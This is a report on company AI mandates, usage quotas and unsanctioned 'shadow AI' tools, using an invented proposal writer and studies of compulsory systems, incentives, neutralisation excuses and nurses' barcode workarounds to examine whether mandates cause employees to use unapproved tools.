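# Company AI mandates, workarounds and unsanctioned tools: what the evidence shows

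## What a mandate, a workaround and an unsanctioned tool are

An AI mandate is a requirement from management that staff use artificial intelligence in their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for anything from a stated expectation, as at Shopify, to enforced adoption, as at Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not take up the tools. Employees have also been bringing in AI tools of their own. In September 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited Microsoft research that put the share of UK employees who had used AI tools without their employer's approval at 71%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. Mandates may push people towards unapproved tools, or both may simply have spread at the same time. Telling these possibilities apart requires separate terms for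 several things that often go by one name.

Ruth, an invented employee, writes proposals for a firm that sells laboratory equipment. In January the firm buys an AI assistant, gives everyone an account and orders each employee to send it at least 100 prompts a month. The order is a mandate, and because it sets a minimum amount of use, it is also a usage quota. The assistant is an approved tool because the firm has cleared it for work and controls the accounts. The system keeps usage logs, which are automatic records of who used it, when and how much.

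The assistant works badly on the eighty-page tender documents that hospitals send, so Ruth pastes them into the chatbot she already uses at home and copies the summary into her proposal. That chatbot is an unsanctioned tool, and would be even if the firm had bought the same product, because the account is hers and the firm cannot see into it. Using it is a workaround, an informal departure from the prescribed way of using a system, which people make to get work done or to avoid the system. By the last week of the month her count on the assistant stands at 60, and she sends it forty trivial questions. This is metric gaming, because it raises the number without increasing the useful work the number is meant to measure. She has told a colleague about the chatbot but not her manager, so for him it is hidden use. When he signs off the proposal, he does not know that software summarised the tender,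 what it left out, or where the text of the tender is now stored. This is an oversight gap, a point where the people responsible for the work cannot see or check how someone did it.

### Required, approved, disclosed

Accounts of cases like Ruth's tend to confuse three questions: whether the firm requires the use, whether it has approved the tool, and whether the worker reveals the use. The answer to one doesn't determine the others, and all eight combinations of answers could occur at Ruth's firm.

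| Does the firm require AI use? | Has it approved the tool? | Does Ruth tell her manager? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | She drafts in the assistant and notes this on the proposal |
| Yes | Yes | No | She drafts in the assistant and passes the text off as her own |
| Yes | No | Yes | The sales director orders AI-drafted proposals before the firm has cleared any tool; she uses her own chatbot and says so |
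| Yes | No | No | She meets the same order with her own chatbot and keeps quiet |
| No | Yes | Yes | The assistant is optional; she uses it openly |
| No | Yes | No | The assistant is optional; she uses it and takes the credit for her speed |
| No | No | Yes | The firm bans outside chatbots; her manager knows she uses one and looks away |
| No | No | No | The firm bans outside chatbots; she uses one on her phone and tells nobody |

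People hide AI tools that nobody has forbidden. The Australian Government's guidance page for employers, *Manage unapproved AI use*, lists among the reasons for concealment that staff may regard AI use as cheating or fear looking lazy. Neither worry goes away when the firm approves the tool. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found professionals quite willing to conceal how little effort a piece of work had taken. One software developer let AI do all the work while appearing to lead the project.

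By contrast, a banned tool can be used with a supervisor's knowledge. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whom worked where generative AI was prohibited. One participant, who occasionally supervises other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to prohibited use and expected to continue doing so as long as people used the tools responsibly.

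Disclosure is the hardest of the three to define, because it depends on who is being told. Ruth's use is open to her neighbour but hidden from her manager, so a yes-or-no question about whether she "hides" it would get an arbitrary answer. Van Nuenen and colleagues similarly argue that a policy requiring everyone to disclose to everyone doesn't fit workplaces where people already decide what to show to whom.

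### To use a system, to use AI, to deliver more

Mandates differ in what management actually demands, and there are reasons to expect the reactions to differ too.

The oldest form of mandate is an order to use one named system. Any trouble is likely to come from the system itself, when it fits the job badly. *Theory of Workarounds* (Alter, 2014) lists four preconditions for a workaround: an existing process or policy, a goal, a perceived obstacle to that goal, and the ability to think of another route and take it. An unsuitable compulsory system supplies the first three. In one of Alter's examples, insurance call-centre operators had to complete a set of data fields before the software would give them a price, so they typed in dummy data, without using any outside tool. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) distinguishes three ways around an unhelpful system: doing the task without IT, such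 as on paper; using an approved tool in an unexpected way; or bringing in an unapproved one. Evidence that a mandate led to workarounds therefore doesn't show that it led people to use unsanctioned tools.

A usage quota requires employees to use AI a minimum amount, whatever they use it for. The easiest way to meet it is to pad the count with needless queries. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its internal assistant 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan for repeated ones. Many employees stopped at exactly 200, and a good part of what they sent was repetitive or unrelated to work. Like Ruth's company, this one set a quota for a named system. Prompts to Ruth's home chatbot don't count towards her quota of 100, so she has a reason to pad but also some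 reason to move her real work back to the approved tool. If managers asked staff only to show that they used AI, without naming a tool, the quota would give her no reason to move that work back.

An output target sets the result and leaves people to choose the means. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have passed review and been added to the product. If Ruth's director demanded twice as many proposals, padding the assistant's log would not help her. She would want the strongest tool she could get, and if that were the chatbot on her own account, the target would give her a motive to use it that the quota does not. The strength of that motive depends on the tools the firm supplies.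 The company in the study paid for commercial coding tools without limiting tokens or the number of users, so its engineers had less reason than most to look elsewhere. An output target can also lead people to inflate the measure, for example by splitting one change into several, and can create more work for whoever has to check the output.

All this is reasoning from incentives. It suggests that whether mandates cause unsanctioned use may depend on the kind of mandate, and that an average across all kinds could hide a rise under one and a fall under another.

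### Shadow IT and shadow AI

Employees used unapproved technology at work long before chatbots existed. This is called shadow IT, and it covers any hardware, software or service that people use for work without the IT department's approval. NCSC's *Shadow IT*, guidance from 2023, gives the example of sensitive company data kept in an employee's personal cloud storage, and notes that employees rarely act out of malice. Usually they are struggling to finish a task with the tools the firm provides. A personal phone under an effective bring-your-own-device policy does not count, because the organisation has agreed to the device and keeps some control over its data.

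Writers disagree about whether shadow IT has to be secret. The NCSC speaks of "unknown assets", and a systematic review, *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (2019), likewise treats shadow IT as covert. Haag and Eckhardt require only that approval be missing, and they count both open and covert use. Their definition is more useful here because it treats whether anyone knew as a separate question. Alter retells the case of a hotel marketing manager who got round a strict limit on internet bandwidth by paying for a private network connection, with the tacit support of the boss and the hotel's general manager. This is plainly shadow IT under Haag and Eckhardt's definition, but it is unclear whether it would be under one that requires secrecy. Haag and Eckhardt also point out that shadow IT need not be a workaround. A team may start using WhatsApp because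 colleagues expect it, even when there is no obstacle to get round.

Shadow AI is shadow IT in which the unsanctioned tool is an AI system. The boundary is not always clear, because approval can attach to a product, an account, a feature or a purpose. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior staff at 27 Australian operators of communications, energy and water infrastructure. The researchers heard of employees who used approved technology, on data they were authorized to open, in ways that nobody had assessed. Vendors also switched on AI features in software the firms already owned. Haag and Eckhardt would count an unapproved Excel macro as shadow IT. For AI, it is simpler to define approval by tool and account, and to class unapproved uses of an approved tool as workarounds.

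Unsanctioned AI differs from earlier unsanctioned tools because it also produces part of the work. If Ruth had put the tender in a private Dropbox folder, the firm would have lost control of a copy, but the document would not have changed. The chatbot also receives a copy, and unless she has set specific privacy controls, the provider may retain it or use it to improve the service, a risk that ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* reports from the NCSC's 2026 briefing. The chatbot's summary then goes into a proposal under the firm's name, and if it omits a delivery condition, nothing in the firm's records connects the omission to the tool. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the cumulative effect "assurance erosion", in which an organisation can appear compliant and still lack the records to show how its people did the work.

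An agent can also act. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, define an agent as software that reaches a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools to carry those actions out, such as a command line, a browser or access to files. It acts with the privileges of the person who started it. If Ruth installed one, it could read whatever she can read in the customer database and send messages from her account, and it might leave behind scripts and scheduled jobs that the IT department has not approved either. It is hard to say how common unsanctioned agents are. Interviewees at the Australian operators, who spoke between December 2025 and April 2026, reported none, but they were mostly senior managers, who might not know about such software. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurements of developers' machines that found connectors for agents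 outside the central inventory. The interviews covered utilities and telecoms firms and the vendor's data covered programmers, so both findings may be right for their own populations.

### What would show that a mandate caused unsanctioned use

If a survey found more unsanctioned AI use in firms with mandates than in firms without, there could be several explanations other than mandates causing it. Leaders' enthusiasm for AI may lead to both. Some of the Australian interviewees described staff who took their leaders' interest in AI as permission to experiment, and the same interest could easily lead those leaders to issue a mandate. Unsanctioned use may also lead to mandates. In several of these organisations, employees were already using ChatGPT when the policies arrived, and many firms rolled out approved tools partly to draw them away from it. If a firm then makes the approved tool compulsory,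 its mandate is a result of the unsanctioned use. A mandate may also come with a change in which tools count as unsanctioned. When a firm publishes its first list of approved tools along with the mandate, a chatbot that managers had tolerated for a year can become unsanctioned even though employees use it as they did before.

To rule these out, a researcher needs similar staff with and without the mandate over the same months, and a record of the outside tools both groups use before and after it starts. The usual method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affects with the change in a group that it does not yet affect. For example, Ruth's firm might impose its quota on the northern office in March but not on the southern one. Suppose that from February to May the share of staff who use outside chatbots rises from 20% to 35% in the north, and from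 22% to 30% in the south, perhaps because a much better chatbot came out in April. The estimated effect of the quota is the 15-point rise in the north minus the 8-point rise in the south, or 7 percentage points. This estimate holds only if the share would have risen equally in both offices without the quota, and if the southern staff did not change their habits because they expected a quota too.

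Gong and colleagues had something close to this set-up, by accident. Headquarters decided to halve the quota to 100 queries and told the branches in a memo. Some local offices took the memo as binding and others as a suggestion, so the lower target reached different branches in different months. This allows a causal estimate of moving from a demanding quota to a milder one, but not of introducing the original mandate, which reached every branch at once and left no comparison group. The company that He and colleagues studied likewise introduced its output target for everyone on a single date, so the effect of the announcement cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed across the company that month.

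Company records can miss the use of outside tools. The medical-device company's logs held the full text of every query to its own assistant but nothing from any other. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) uses records from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, whose internal gateway counts the tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) that engineers use with coding agents. The gateway does not track chatbots or other assistants, so an engineer with no recorded use may still use AI heavily. Network monitoring detects some outside traffic from company machines, but not the use of outside tools on private phones.

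Surveys can capture the use of outside tools on personal phones, but they rely on employees being candid, and a mandate may affect how candid they are. Haag and Eckhardt suggested, as a hypothesis for others to test, that where managers consistently enforce the official system, people will conceal the unofficial one to avoid punishment. If they are right, a mandate could reduce the number of people who admit to using outside tools while the number who use them stays level or grows, and a before-and-after survey would make the mandate look successful. Few studies have both a comparison group and a measure of outside use that the mandate does not distort.

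## Why compulsory systems produce workarounds: theories and their tests

Researchers who first tried to explain why people use new systems at work studied systems that people were free to ignore. In his 1986 doctoral thesis, Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model, which explains use by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the degree to which a person thinks a system would improve their job performance, and perceived ease of use is the degree to which they think using it would take no effort. In the original model, both beliefs shape the person's attitude to the system, and the attitude shapes their intention to use it, which leads to use. Ease of use also acts indirectly, by making a system seem more useful. Ahmad and Basden reviewed later research in *Non-Discretionary Use of Information System and the Technology Acceptance Model* and found that usefulness consistently predicted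 people's intentions, while ease of use did so less reliably.

Davis built the model for optional systems and wrote that it would need extending for compulsory ones. Intentions predict what people do only if they can act on them, and a clerk who would rather not use a compulsory system uses it anyway. The model also tries to explain differences in how much people use a system, but Ahmad and Basden point out that if everyone has to use it, the amount of use is always 100% and indicates nothing about the quality of their experience with it.

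### A bank shuts down its old system

In *Do I Really Have to?*, Brown, Massey and colleagues (2002) tested the model on bank staff who had to use a new computer banking system. The bank trained them on it, introduced it and then shut down the old one. The researchers tried the original model and a shorter version that left out attitude.

Ahmad and Basden report that only two links in the original version of the model were statistically significant. Staff who found the system easier to use thought it more useful, and those who thought it more useful had a better attitude to it. Attitude had no significant effect on intention, so nothing in the model explained whether staff intended to use the system. In the shorter version, ease of use overtook usefulness as the main predictor of intention. This makes sense if the mandate has already settled whether the system is worth using, and employees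 only have to wonder how much trouble it will be.

The setting was typical of banking at the time. *Managing Change in Mandatory Adoption Situations* (Massey, Montoya-Weiss and Brown, 1997) described a holding company that had bought nearly 30 banks and was converting them all to a common platform. A survey went to about 2,000 employees at 20 of the banks. The 2002 study may have grown out of that project. It examined only compulsory use, so its comparison with optional systems relies on other researchers' findings. An unusually awkward system could have produced the same pattern.

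Venkatesh and Davis (2000) compared compulsory and optional systems more directly. As Ahmad and Basden describe it, they followed staff at four companies, two with a compulsory new system and two with an optional one, and questioned them before the launch and one and three months after it. They measured "subjective norm", a person's sense that people important to them think they should do something. This directly raised people's intention to use the system at the compulsory sites, beyond the effects of usefulness and ease of use, but not at the optional ones. The effect was strongest before and just after the launch and faded as people got to know the system. *Organisational Influences on Attitudes in Mandatory System Use Environments* (2005), a study of a compulsory system at another multi-bank holding company or perhaps the same one, likewise found that social pressure and top management's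 commitment mattered at different times, depending largely on people's direct experience of the system.

If AI mandates work the same way, an order from the chief executive should influence staff most in the first weeks, and their own experience of the tool should matter more after that. A study that measured responses a month after an announcement could therefore miss much of the unsanctioned use that comes later.

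### What the amount of use leaves out

People who dislike a compulsory system can show it in how they use it. Rawstorne and colleagues (2000) studied nurses who had to use a hospital information system, and measured three things they did with its care plans rather than asking whether they used it. The technology acceptance model predicted two of these, planning care from the plans and teaching students with them, but not the third, updating a plan whenever the patient's condition changed. According to Ahmad and Basden, nurses saved up their updates for the end of the day or week. A monthly count of updated plans could look normal even if the nurse on the next shift was reading an old one.

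Dislike of a compulsory system can also show up outside people's use of it. Adamson and Shine (2003) studied a bank's treasury department where staff turnover was high and both the front and back offices were complaining a few months after a compulsory system arrived. Because use was compulsory, they modelled satisfaction instead. Earlier work had linked dissatisfaction with compulsory systems to low morale, poor customer service and attempts at sabotage.

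AI mandates differ from the banking case in a way that affects how far its findings apply. Brown and colleagues defined mandated use as use that people need "in order to keep and perform their job". Once the old system was gone, a bank clerk couldn't serve a customer without the new one. Ruth, the invented writer of proposals for a laboratory supplier, can still write a proposal without AI. She needs the assistant only to keep her job, because her firm requires 100 prompts a month. Her use can vary and her managers can count it, which is presumably why so many firms do. But the count includes both use she would have chosen anyway and use she makes only because it is counted. Researchers on older business systems similarly distinguished the compulsory minimum from voluntary use beyond it. Under a quota, managers can see voluntary use only above the minimum.

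### Four responses to the same order

A theory of workarounds has to explain why colleagues under the same mandate behave differently. Bhattacherjee and colleagues (2018), in *User Response to Mandatory IT Use*, address this with a psychological theory of how people cope with stressful events. Like Ahmad and Basden, they argue that the amount of use means little when everyone has to use the system, so they classify how people respond to it.

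In their theory, a worker who faces a compulsory system makes two judgements. The first is whether the system is an opportunity, perhaps to work faster or make fewer errors, or a threat, perhaps to their time, standing or way of working. The second is how much control they think they have over the situation, given their skills, time and freedom. The two judgements together determine how the worker responds. The last column of the table applies the theory to invented colleagues of Ruth's.

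| The system looks like | Control | Response | Under a quota of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opportunity | High | Engaged | Learns the assistant thoroughly and finds new uses for it |
| An opportunity | Low | Compliant | Uses it for the tasks in the training course and leaves it there |
| A threat | Low | Reluctant | Puts it off, complains, and sends the prompts because there is no way out |
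| A threat | High | Deviant | Writes a small script that sends the prompts |

Control has opposite effects in the two halves of the table, making willing users engaged and unwilling users deviant. A firm that responds to workarounds by training its staff and giving them more freedom may therefore get more workarounds from those who still see the system as a threat, because they are now better at working around it.

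Bhattacherjee and colleagues tested the theory on physicians who had to enter their orders for drugs and tests into a computer system. They held 47 interviews with 42 physicians over eight years. All four responses occurred, and physicians moved from one to another as they came to judge the system, or their own control over it, differently. An employee who resists in the first month of a rollout may therefore not keep resisting. At most five physicians can have been interviewed more than once, so much of the evidence on how individuals changed must come from their own recollections. Since every physician was under the same compulsion, the study shows how responses differ within a mandate, but it can't show how many of the deviant physicians would have worked around an optional system too, or simply not have used it.

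Ruth is hard to place in the table because she likes AI but objects to the firm's assistant. Physicians had one ordering system to judge, whereas Ruth has the assistant at work and a better chatbot at home. She is engaged with the chatbot and deviant towards the assistant. With AI, the most enthusiastic employees could be among the most likely to use unsanctioned tools.

### From obstacle to consequence

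In Alter's theory, people work around a system because something seems to stand between them and a goal, whether or not they dislike the system. The obstacle can be a missing feature, a breakdown, a rule or a management expectation, so a quota can be an obstacle even if the tool has no faults. The obstacle only has to be perceived, so if Ruth believes that the assistant can't read tenders, she will look for another way even if the vendor fixed the problem last week.

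She then thinks of possible workarounds and compares them, considering what she stands to gain, the effort, the risk, and what her managers check and reward. If one looks better than carrying on as prescribed, she takes it, which affects her own work and then other people's. The types of workaround that Alter collected from earlier research include substituting for an inadequate resource, building a shadow system, colluding with colleagues and pretending to comply. Ruth's home chatbot is an example of the first, and her forty trivial prompts in the same month are an example of the last.

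Workarounds can have good or bad consequences, often both at once. They let work continue when it would otherwise have stopped, but they may also make it less safe, and a shortcut in one office can cause trouble in another. Sometimes the organisation notices the workaround and redesigns its process around it, roughly as firms do when they buy a licence for a chatbot that many of their staff already use.

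The theory is hard to refute, because almost any workaround fits its sequence once somebody has identified a goal and an obstacle. *Why Work Around the Process*, a study of employees' decisions in six organisations, gives some support for the starting point, tracing the motive for workarounds to a misalignment that the employees perceived. The sequence also helps identify where a mandate would act. Forcing people onto a poor tool creates an obstacle, a penalty changes the comparison, and an output target changes the goal. Whether any of these would send people to an outside tool depends on how large the effects are, and the economics of incentives is more help there.

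### What a quota pays for

The management scholar Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. Universities, for instance, hope for good teaching but reward publications. An AI usage quota fits the pattern closely, because the firm hopes for better proposals but rewards the number of prompts.

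Suppose Ruth has 60 tasks a month on which the assistant helps, and each takes one query. With a quota of 100, she has to make up the other 40. If the firm raises the quota to 200, she has to make up 140, or 70% of her queries. At half a minute each, that takes her 70 minutes a month instead of 20. A colleague with 150 useful tasks makes up only 50 queries under the higher quota, and both employees are logged at 200. The firm set the quota partly to learn who was using AI, but the counts no longer distinguish two employees whose useful work with it is very different. A quota also gives no reward for the 201st query, so people who send queries only to meet it should stop at the threshold, as many did at the Chinese medical-device company with that quota.

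Padding does harm beyond the time it wastes, and Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker receives a fixed wage plus a payment for each measured result, and divides effort among several tasks. The worker adds effort to a task until the extra reward no longer outweighs the extra burden. If two tasks compete for the same attention, paying more for one draws effort away from the other. Some tasks can't be measured, so the firm can't pay for them directly. If such a task is valuable, the firm may do best to lower the payment for the measured task, even to zero, and rely on the work people will do for a plain salary. This result depends on people doing some work without a bonus, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume and which seems true of most salaried staff.

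Reading the tender properly is the task of Ruth's that is hard to measure. The quota is only 20 minutes a month, so it takes little attention from this. An output target is more dangerous, because she can produce many more proposals by reading each tender less carefully.

### When the outside tool is worth the risk

Using an outside tool is a different workaround from padding, so it needs a second invented example. Suppose that Ruth has 40 tasks a month that she could do with either the approved assistant, which saves her 5 minutes a task, or the chatbot at home, which saves her 15. Using the chatbot saves her an extra 10 minutes a task, or 400 minutes a month. She has to weigh that against the chance that the firm catches her, multiplied by what it would cost her. If the chance is 5% a month and the cost, perhaps a lost bonus, is £2,000, the expected cost is £100 a month.

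Saving an extra 400 minutes is worth more than £100 to her only if she values each minute at more than 25 pence. If finishing early only lets her take things a little more slowly, she may value a saved minute at 10 pence. The extra saving is then worth £40, so she stays with the assistant.

The usage quota reduces her saving slightly. Tasks she takes outside don't count towards it, so she has to make up a query to replace each one. Those 40 extra queries take 20 minutes, which cuts her saving from 400 minutes to 380 and raises the break-even point from 25 pence a minute to a little over 26. A colleague who values a saved minute at 40 pence gained £160 by going outside before the quota and gains £152 after it, still well above the £100. The quota pulls work back to the approved tool only weakly, because that tool is still 10 minutes slower per task. It would change the behaviour only of someone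 who values a saved minute at between 25 pence and a little over 26.

An output target raises the value of each minute a tool saves. If Ruth's director demands twice as many proposals and ties her bonus to them, she spends the time she saves on more proposals, and each saved minute may be worth 50 pence. The same 400 extra minutes that the outside chatbot saves are then worth £200, twice the expected cost, so she uses it, even though the tools and the chance of discovery haven't changed. If the firm then replaced its assistant with one that saved 13 minutes a task, the outside chatbot would save only 80 extra minutes, worth £40 even under the target, and she would go back to the approved tool. On this reasoning, an output target causes unsanctioned use only where outside tools are clearly better than the approved ones.

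The figures are made up, and the sum leaves out some things that could matter a good deal. A quota could increase outside use by showing people who had never tried AI what it can do, after which they find better versions elsewhere. An output target may also make Ruth less likely to be caught, because her manager needs the proposals too and has less reason to ask how she produced so many. The sum omits the harm to the firm or the hospital if the tender leaks, because most of that harm falls on somebody other than Ruth. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a related question, when employers should restrict what staff do on their own account, and concluded that restrictions should be tightest where performance in the main job is hardest to measure and reward. A firm with a strict output target and loose rules about tools is not obviously wrong by that standard. However, their argument covers outside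 activities that take up only an employee's time, and using an outside chatbot also sends the firm's data outside the company.

### Excuses and punishments

Few people calculate whether the benefits will outweigh the drawbacks before they open a chatbot. Many see themselves as honest employees and need a way to reconcile this with breaking a rule. The criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza argued in 1957 that young offenders mostly accept ordinary moral norms and excuse particular breaches in advance. They called these excuses techniques of neutralisation.

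Siponen and Vance (2010), in *Neutralization: New Insights into the Problem of Employee Information Systems Security Policy Violations*, applied the idea to office computing. They gave administrative staff short stories about an employee who breaks a security rule, for example by sharing a password, and asked how likely they would be to do the same. They also asked about six excuses, all of which Ruth could use. She could say that the tender is due tonight and there is no other way to finish (necessity), that a list of centrifuges will harm nobody (denial of injury), that she is doing it for the team (higher loyalties), that the IT department's rules are absurd (condemning the condemners), that years of good work have earned her some leeway (the ledger), and that nobody explained the policy to her (denial of responsibility).

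Staff who accepted such excuses were much more likely to say that they would break the rule. Once the researchers took this into account, the prospect of formal punishment or of colleagues' disapproval made no significant difference. This fits poorly with deterrence theory, which holds that people obey when punishment is certain, severe and quick, and with the sum above, which includes the chance and cost of being caught. Other research gives deterrence more support. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta (2009) surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies and found that the perceived severity of punishment did more to discourage misuse than its perceived certainty. If so, Ruth's 5% and her £2,000 are not interchangeable, and a frightening penalty that the firm rarely applies could deter more than multiplying the two suggests.

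Both studies asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, which may differ from what they do under deadline pressure. Closer to the subject of this report, Silic, Barlow and Back (2017) surveyed employees of four organisations about shadow IT in *A New Perspective on Neutralization and Deterrence*. They looked at actual behaviour as well as stated intentions, and found that neutralisation predicted the use of unauthorised tools. It is hard to tell from a survey whether people had these excuses before they began using the tools, because someone who has used a private file-sharing account for years has had plenty of time to think of reasons.

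A mandate could make excuses for using unsanctioned tools easier to believe. "The company told us to use AI" is a better excuse than any available to a clerk who shared a password, and an output target with a deadline makes the claim of necessity partly true. According to their managers, some staff at the Australian infrastructure operators needed no excuse beyond their leaders' interest. If mandates work this way, even a vague expectation with no penalty or quota could increase unsanctioned use, which weighing up time and money would not predict. Researchers could test the two explanations in firms where the approved tool is as good as anything outside. Staff there would have the same excuse but no time or money to gain by using another tool, so continued unsanctioned use would support the excuse explanation.

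## Field studies of compulsory systems before AI

Researchers have observed compulsory systems most closely on hospital wards. Many hospitals require nurses to scan barcodes before giving a medicine. The rules specify each step, so an observer beside the nurse can see which ones she follows.

In the prescribed routine, the nurse scans the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine's package at the bedside, and the system compares both with the doctor's electronic prescription. If the patient, drug, dose, route or time doesn't match, it raises an alert. Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, stress that the check can prevent an error only if the nurse completes it before the patient takes the medicine and handles one patient at a time, because medicines prepared in batches can get mixed up. Van der Veen (2018), in *Information technology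 and medication safety*, cites a review in which three studies found fewer errors after hospitals introduced barcodes and one found more. The explanations for the increase included poor training and workarounds.

### Barcodes on doorframes

In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) set out to list what nurses at five American hospitals did instead of following the routine. Between 2003 and 2006, they shadowed nurses on medicine rounds, interviewed them and hospital leaders, sat in on staff meetings, joined one hospital's analysis of how the process could fail, and reviewed a month of the system's logs.

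The researchers found 15 types of workaround. Some nurses left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. Others did the steps in the wrong order, recording a tablet as taken before the patient had swallowed it. Nurses also added steps, such as copying patients' barcodes and scanning the copies instead of the patients. They stuck the copies on doorframes, carts and clipboards, or wore them up their sleeves.

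Koppel and colleagues traced these workarounds to 31 causes. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, labels crinkled, batteries ran down and wireless connections dropped. Some carts were too big for the patients' rooms, so nurses left them in the corridor, where they couldn't see the screen that would have warned them they had the wrong medicine. Most of the causes given as examples are faults in equipment, labels or layout, and hardly any concern nurses' opinions of the system. However, some of this evidence came from the reasons the system makes nurses enter when they skip the check, and few people would admit there that they skipped it to avoid the effort.

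The logs covered 307,698 medicines that nurses gave in December 2005. For 10.3% of them, the nurse had overridden the check, which means recording the medicine without a confirming scan. But a nurse can scan a copied wristband on a doorframe without an override, and the log shows a correct scan. Koppel and colleagues list observation, interviews, meetings and an analysis of possible failures as their evidence for the copied wristbands, but not the logs. The record can also show the wrong dose. In one of their examples, a nurse scans a 10 mg syringe of morphine and gives the 4 mg that the doctor ordered. Recording a partial dose takes extra steps, so the system records that the patient received 10 mg.

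### Three medicines in five

Koppel and colleagues catalogued the kinds of workaround but did not measure how often each one happened. A Dutch team measured this in four hospitals, half of those in the Netherlands that used barcode checks when the team planned its study. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018) covers errors, and *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) covers the circumstances in which nurses departed from the routine.

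Between 2014 and 2016, three pharmacy students watched 272 nurses give 5,793 medicines to 1,230 patients. Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 cases, or 62.7%. The 2018 paper's conclusion gives 66%, but the counts in the later paper support the lower figure. In 36% of those 3,633 cases, the nurse did not follow the basic procedure, for example by not scanning at all. In another 28%, the problem was with scanning the patient, who might have no wristband.

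The study used disguised observation, in which the nurses knew that the students were observing them but not what the students were recording. After each round, the students compared their notes with the hospital's procedures to identify workarounds. This has clear advantages over asking nurses, who may not remember or admit to a skipped scan, and over logs, which can't show whether a scanned barcode was on a patient's wrist or a doorframe. But observers get tired and miss things, and nurses may be more careful than usual while being watched, in which case 62.7% is too low. Observers also can't see why a nurse skipped a step.

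The Dutch figure is six times the American override rate, which shows how much the result depends on whether researchers count overrides or watch nurses. The gap doesn't measure how much the logs missed, because the figures come from different countries and decades, and overrides are a narrower category than workarounds.

The 2020 paper uses odds ratios to compare the conditions under which nurses gave the medicines. The odds of a workaround are the number of cases with one divided by the number without. An odds ratio divides the odds under one condition by the odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The adjusted ratios allow for the other conditions that the researchers recorded.

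| Condition | Medicines given with a workaround | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to five patients per nurse | 1,412 of 3,167 (45%) | Baseline |
| Six or more patients per nurse | 2,221 of 2,626 (85%) | 5.61 (2.90 to 10.83) |
| Round from 6 to 10 in the morning | 1,775 of 3,284 (54%) | Baseline |
| Round from 6 to 10 in the evening | 1,226 of 1,307 (94%) | 3.60 (2.11 to 6.14) |
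| Nurse with less than two years' experience | 541 of 896 (60%) | Baseline |
| Nurse with two years' experience or more | 3,069 of 4,849 (63%) | 1.03 (0.60 to 1.76) |

Nurses with more patients used workarounds far more often, and experienced nurses did so about as often as new ones. This fits with a review of earlier studies, *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, which includes time pressure and operational failures among the problems nurses respond to with workarounds.

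The 5.61 figure may exaggerate the effect of workload, though. The four hospitals averaged four, five, six and seven patients per nurse, and each used software from a different vendor. Comparing busy wards with quiet ones therefore largely means comparing two hospitals with the other two, and some of the difference may be due to their software or habits. Testing whether workload causes workarounds would require changing the workload. Van der Veen and colleagues suggest handing medicine rounds to pharmacy technicians and testing this in a trial that randomises groups of patients or staff rather than individuals.

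### Why the errors don't prove the cause

In the 2018 paper, the adjusted odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when a nurse had used a workaround, with an interval from 2.49 to 3.78. For example, if nurses made errors with 5% of the medicines they gave without a workaround, at that ratio they would make errors with about 14% of those they gave with one.

A difficult shift could cause both the skipped checks and the extra errors, so the link between them doesn't show that skipping checks caused the errors. A nurse with eight patients, two of them confused and one vomiting, is more likely to skip a scan and to make a mistake, and she might have made the same mistake if she had scanned everything. Statistical adjustment can remove only the influences that the observers recorded, and they didn't record how much pressure the nurses were under.

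In 78% of errors the patient missed a medicine altogether. The scan compares a medicine in the nurse's hand with the prescription, so it cannot directly catch one that she never fetched, although a nurse who works through the list on the screen may be less likely to forget it. One lapse might also be counted as both an error and a workaround, since a nurse who forgets a dose also fails to scan it. The check was built to catch medicines that nobody had ordered, which made up 8% of errors, and wrong doses, which made up 6%. Skipping the scan could plainly let those errors through. For the other errors, a workaround may be more a sign of risk than a cause.

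### A warehouse that ran on Excel

Nurses can't bring in their own barcode system, so these studies cover workarounds much more than unsanctioned tools. Office and warehouse staff have more choice. For *Adopted Globally but Unusable Locally* (2019), Davison, Wong and colleagues interviewed 29 of the 199 employees at the Hong Kong warehouse of a European home textiles retailer they call Scatex. In 2010, its headquarters decided that every country should use Microsoft's Navision software for stock, sales and deliveries. Managers in Hong Kong objected that it didn't suit the way they worked, but headquarters overruled them, and Navision replaced the local system in November 2016.

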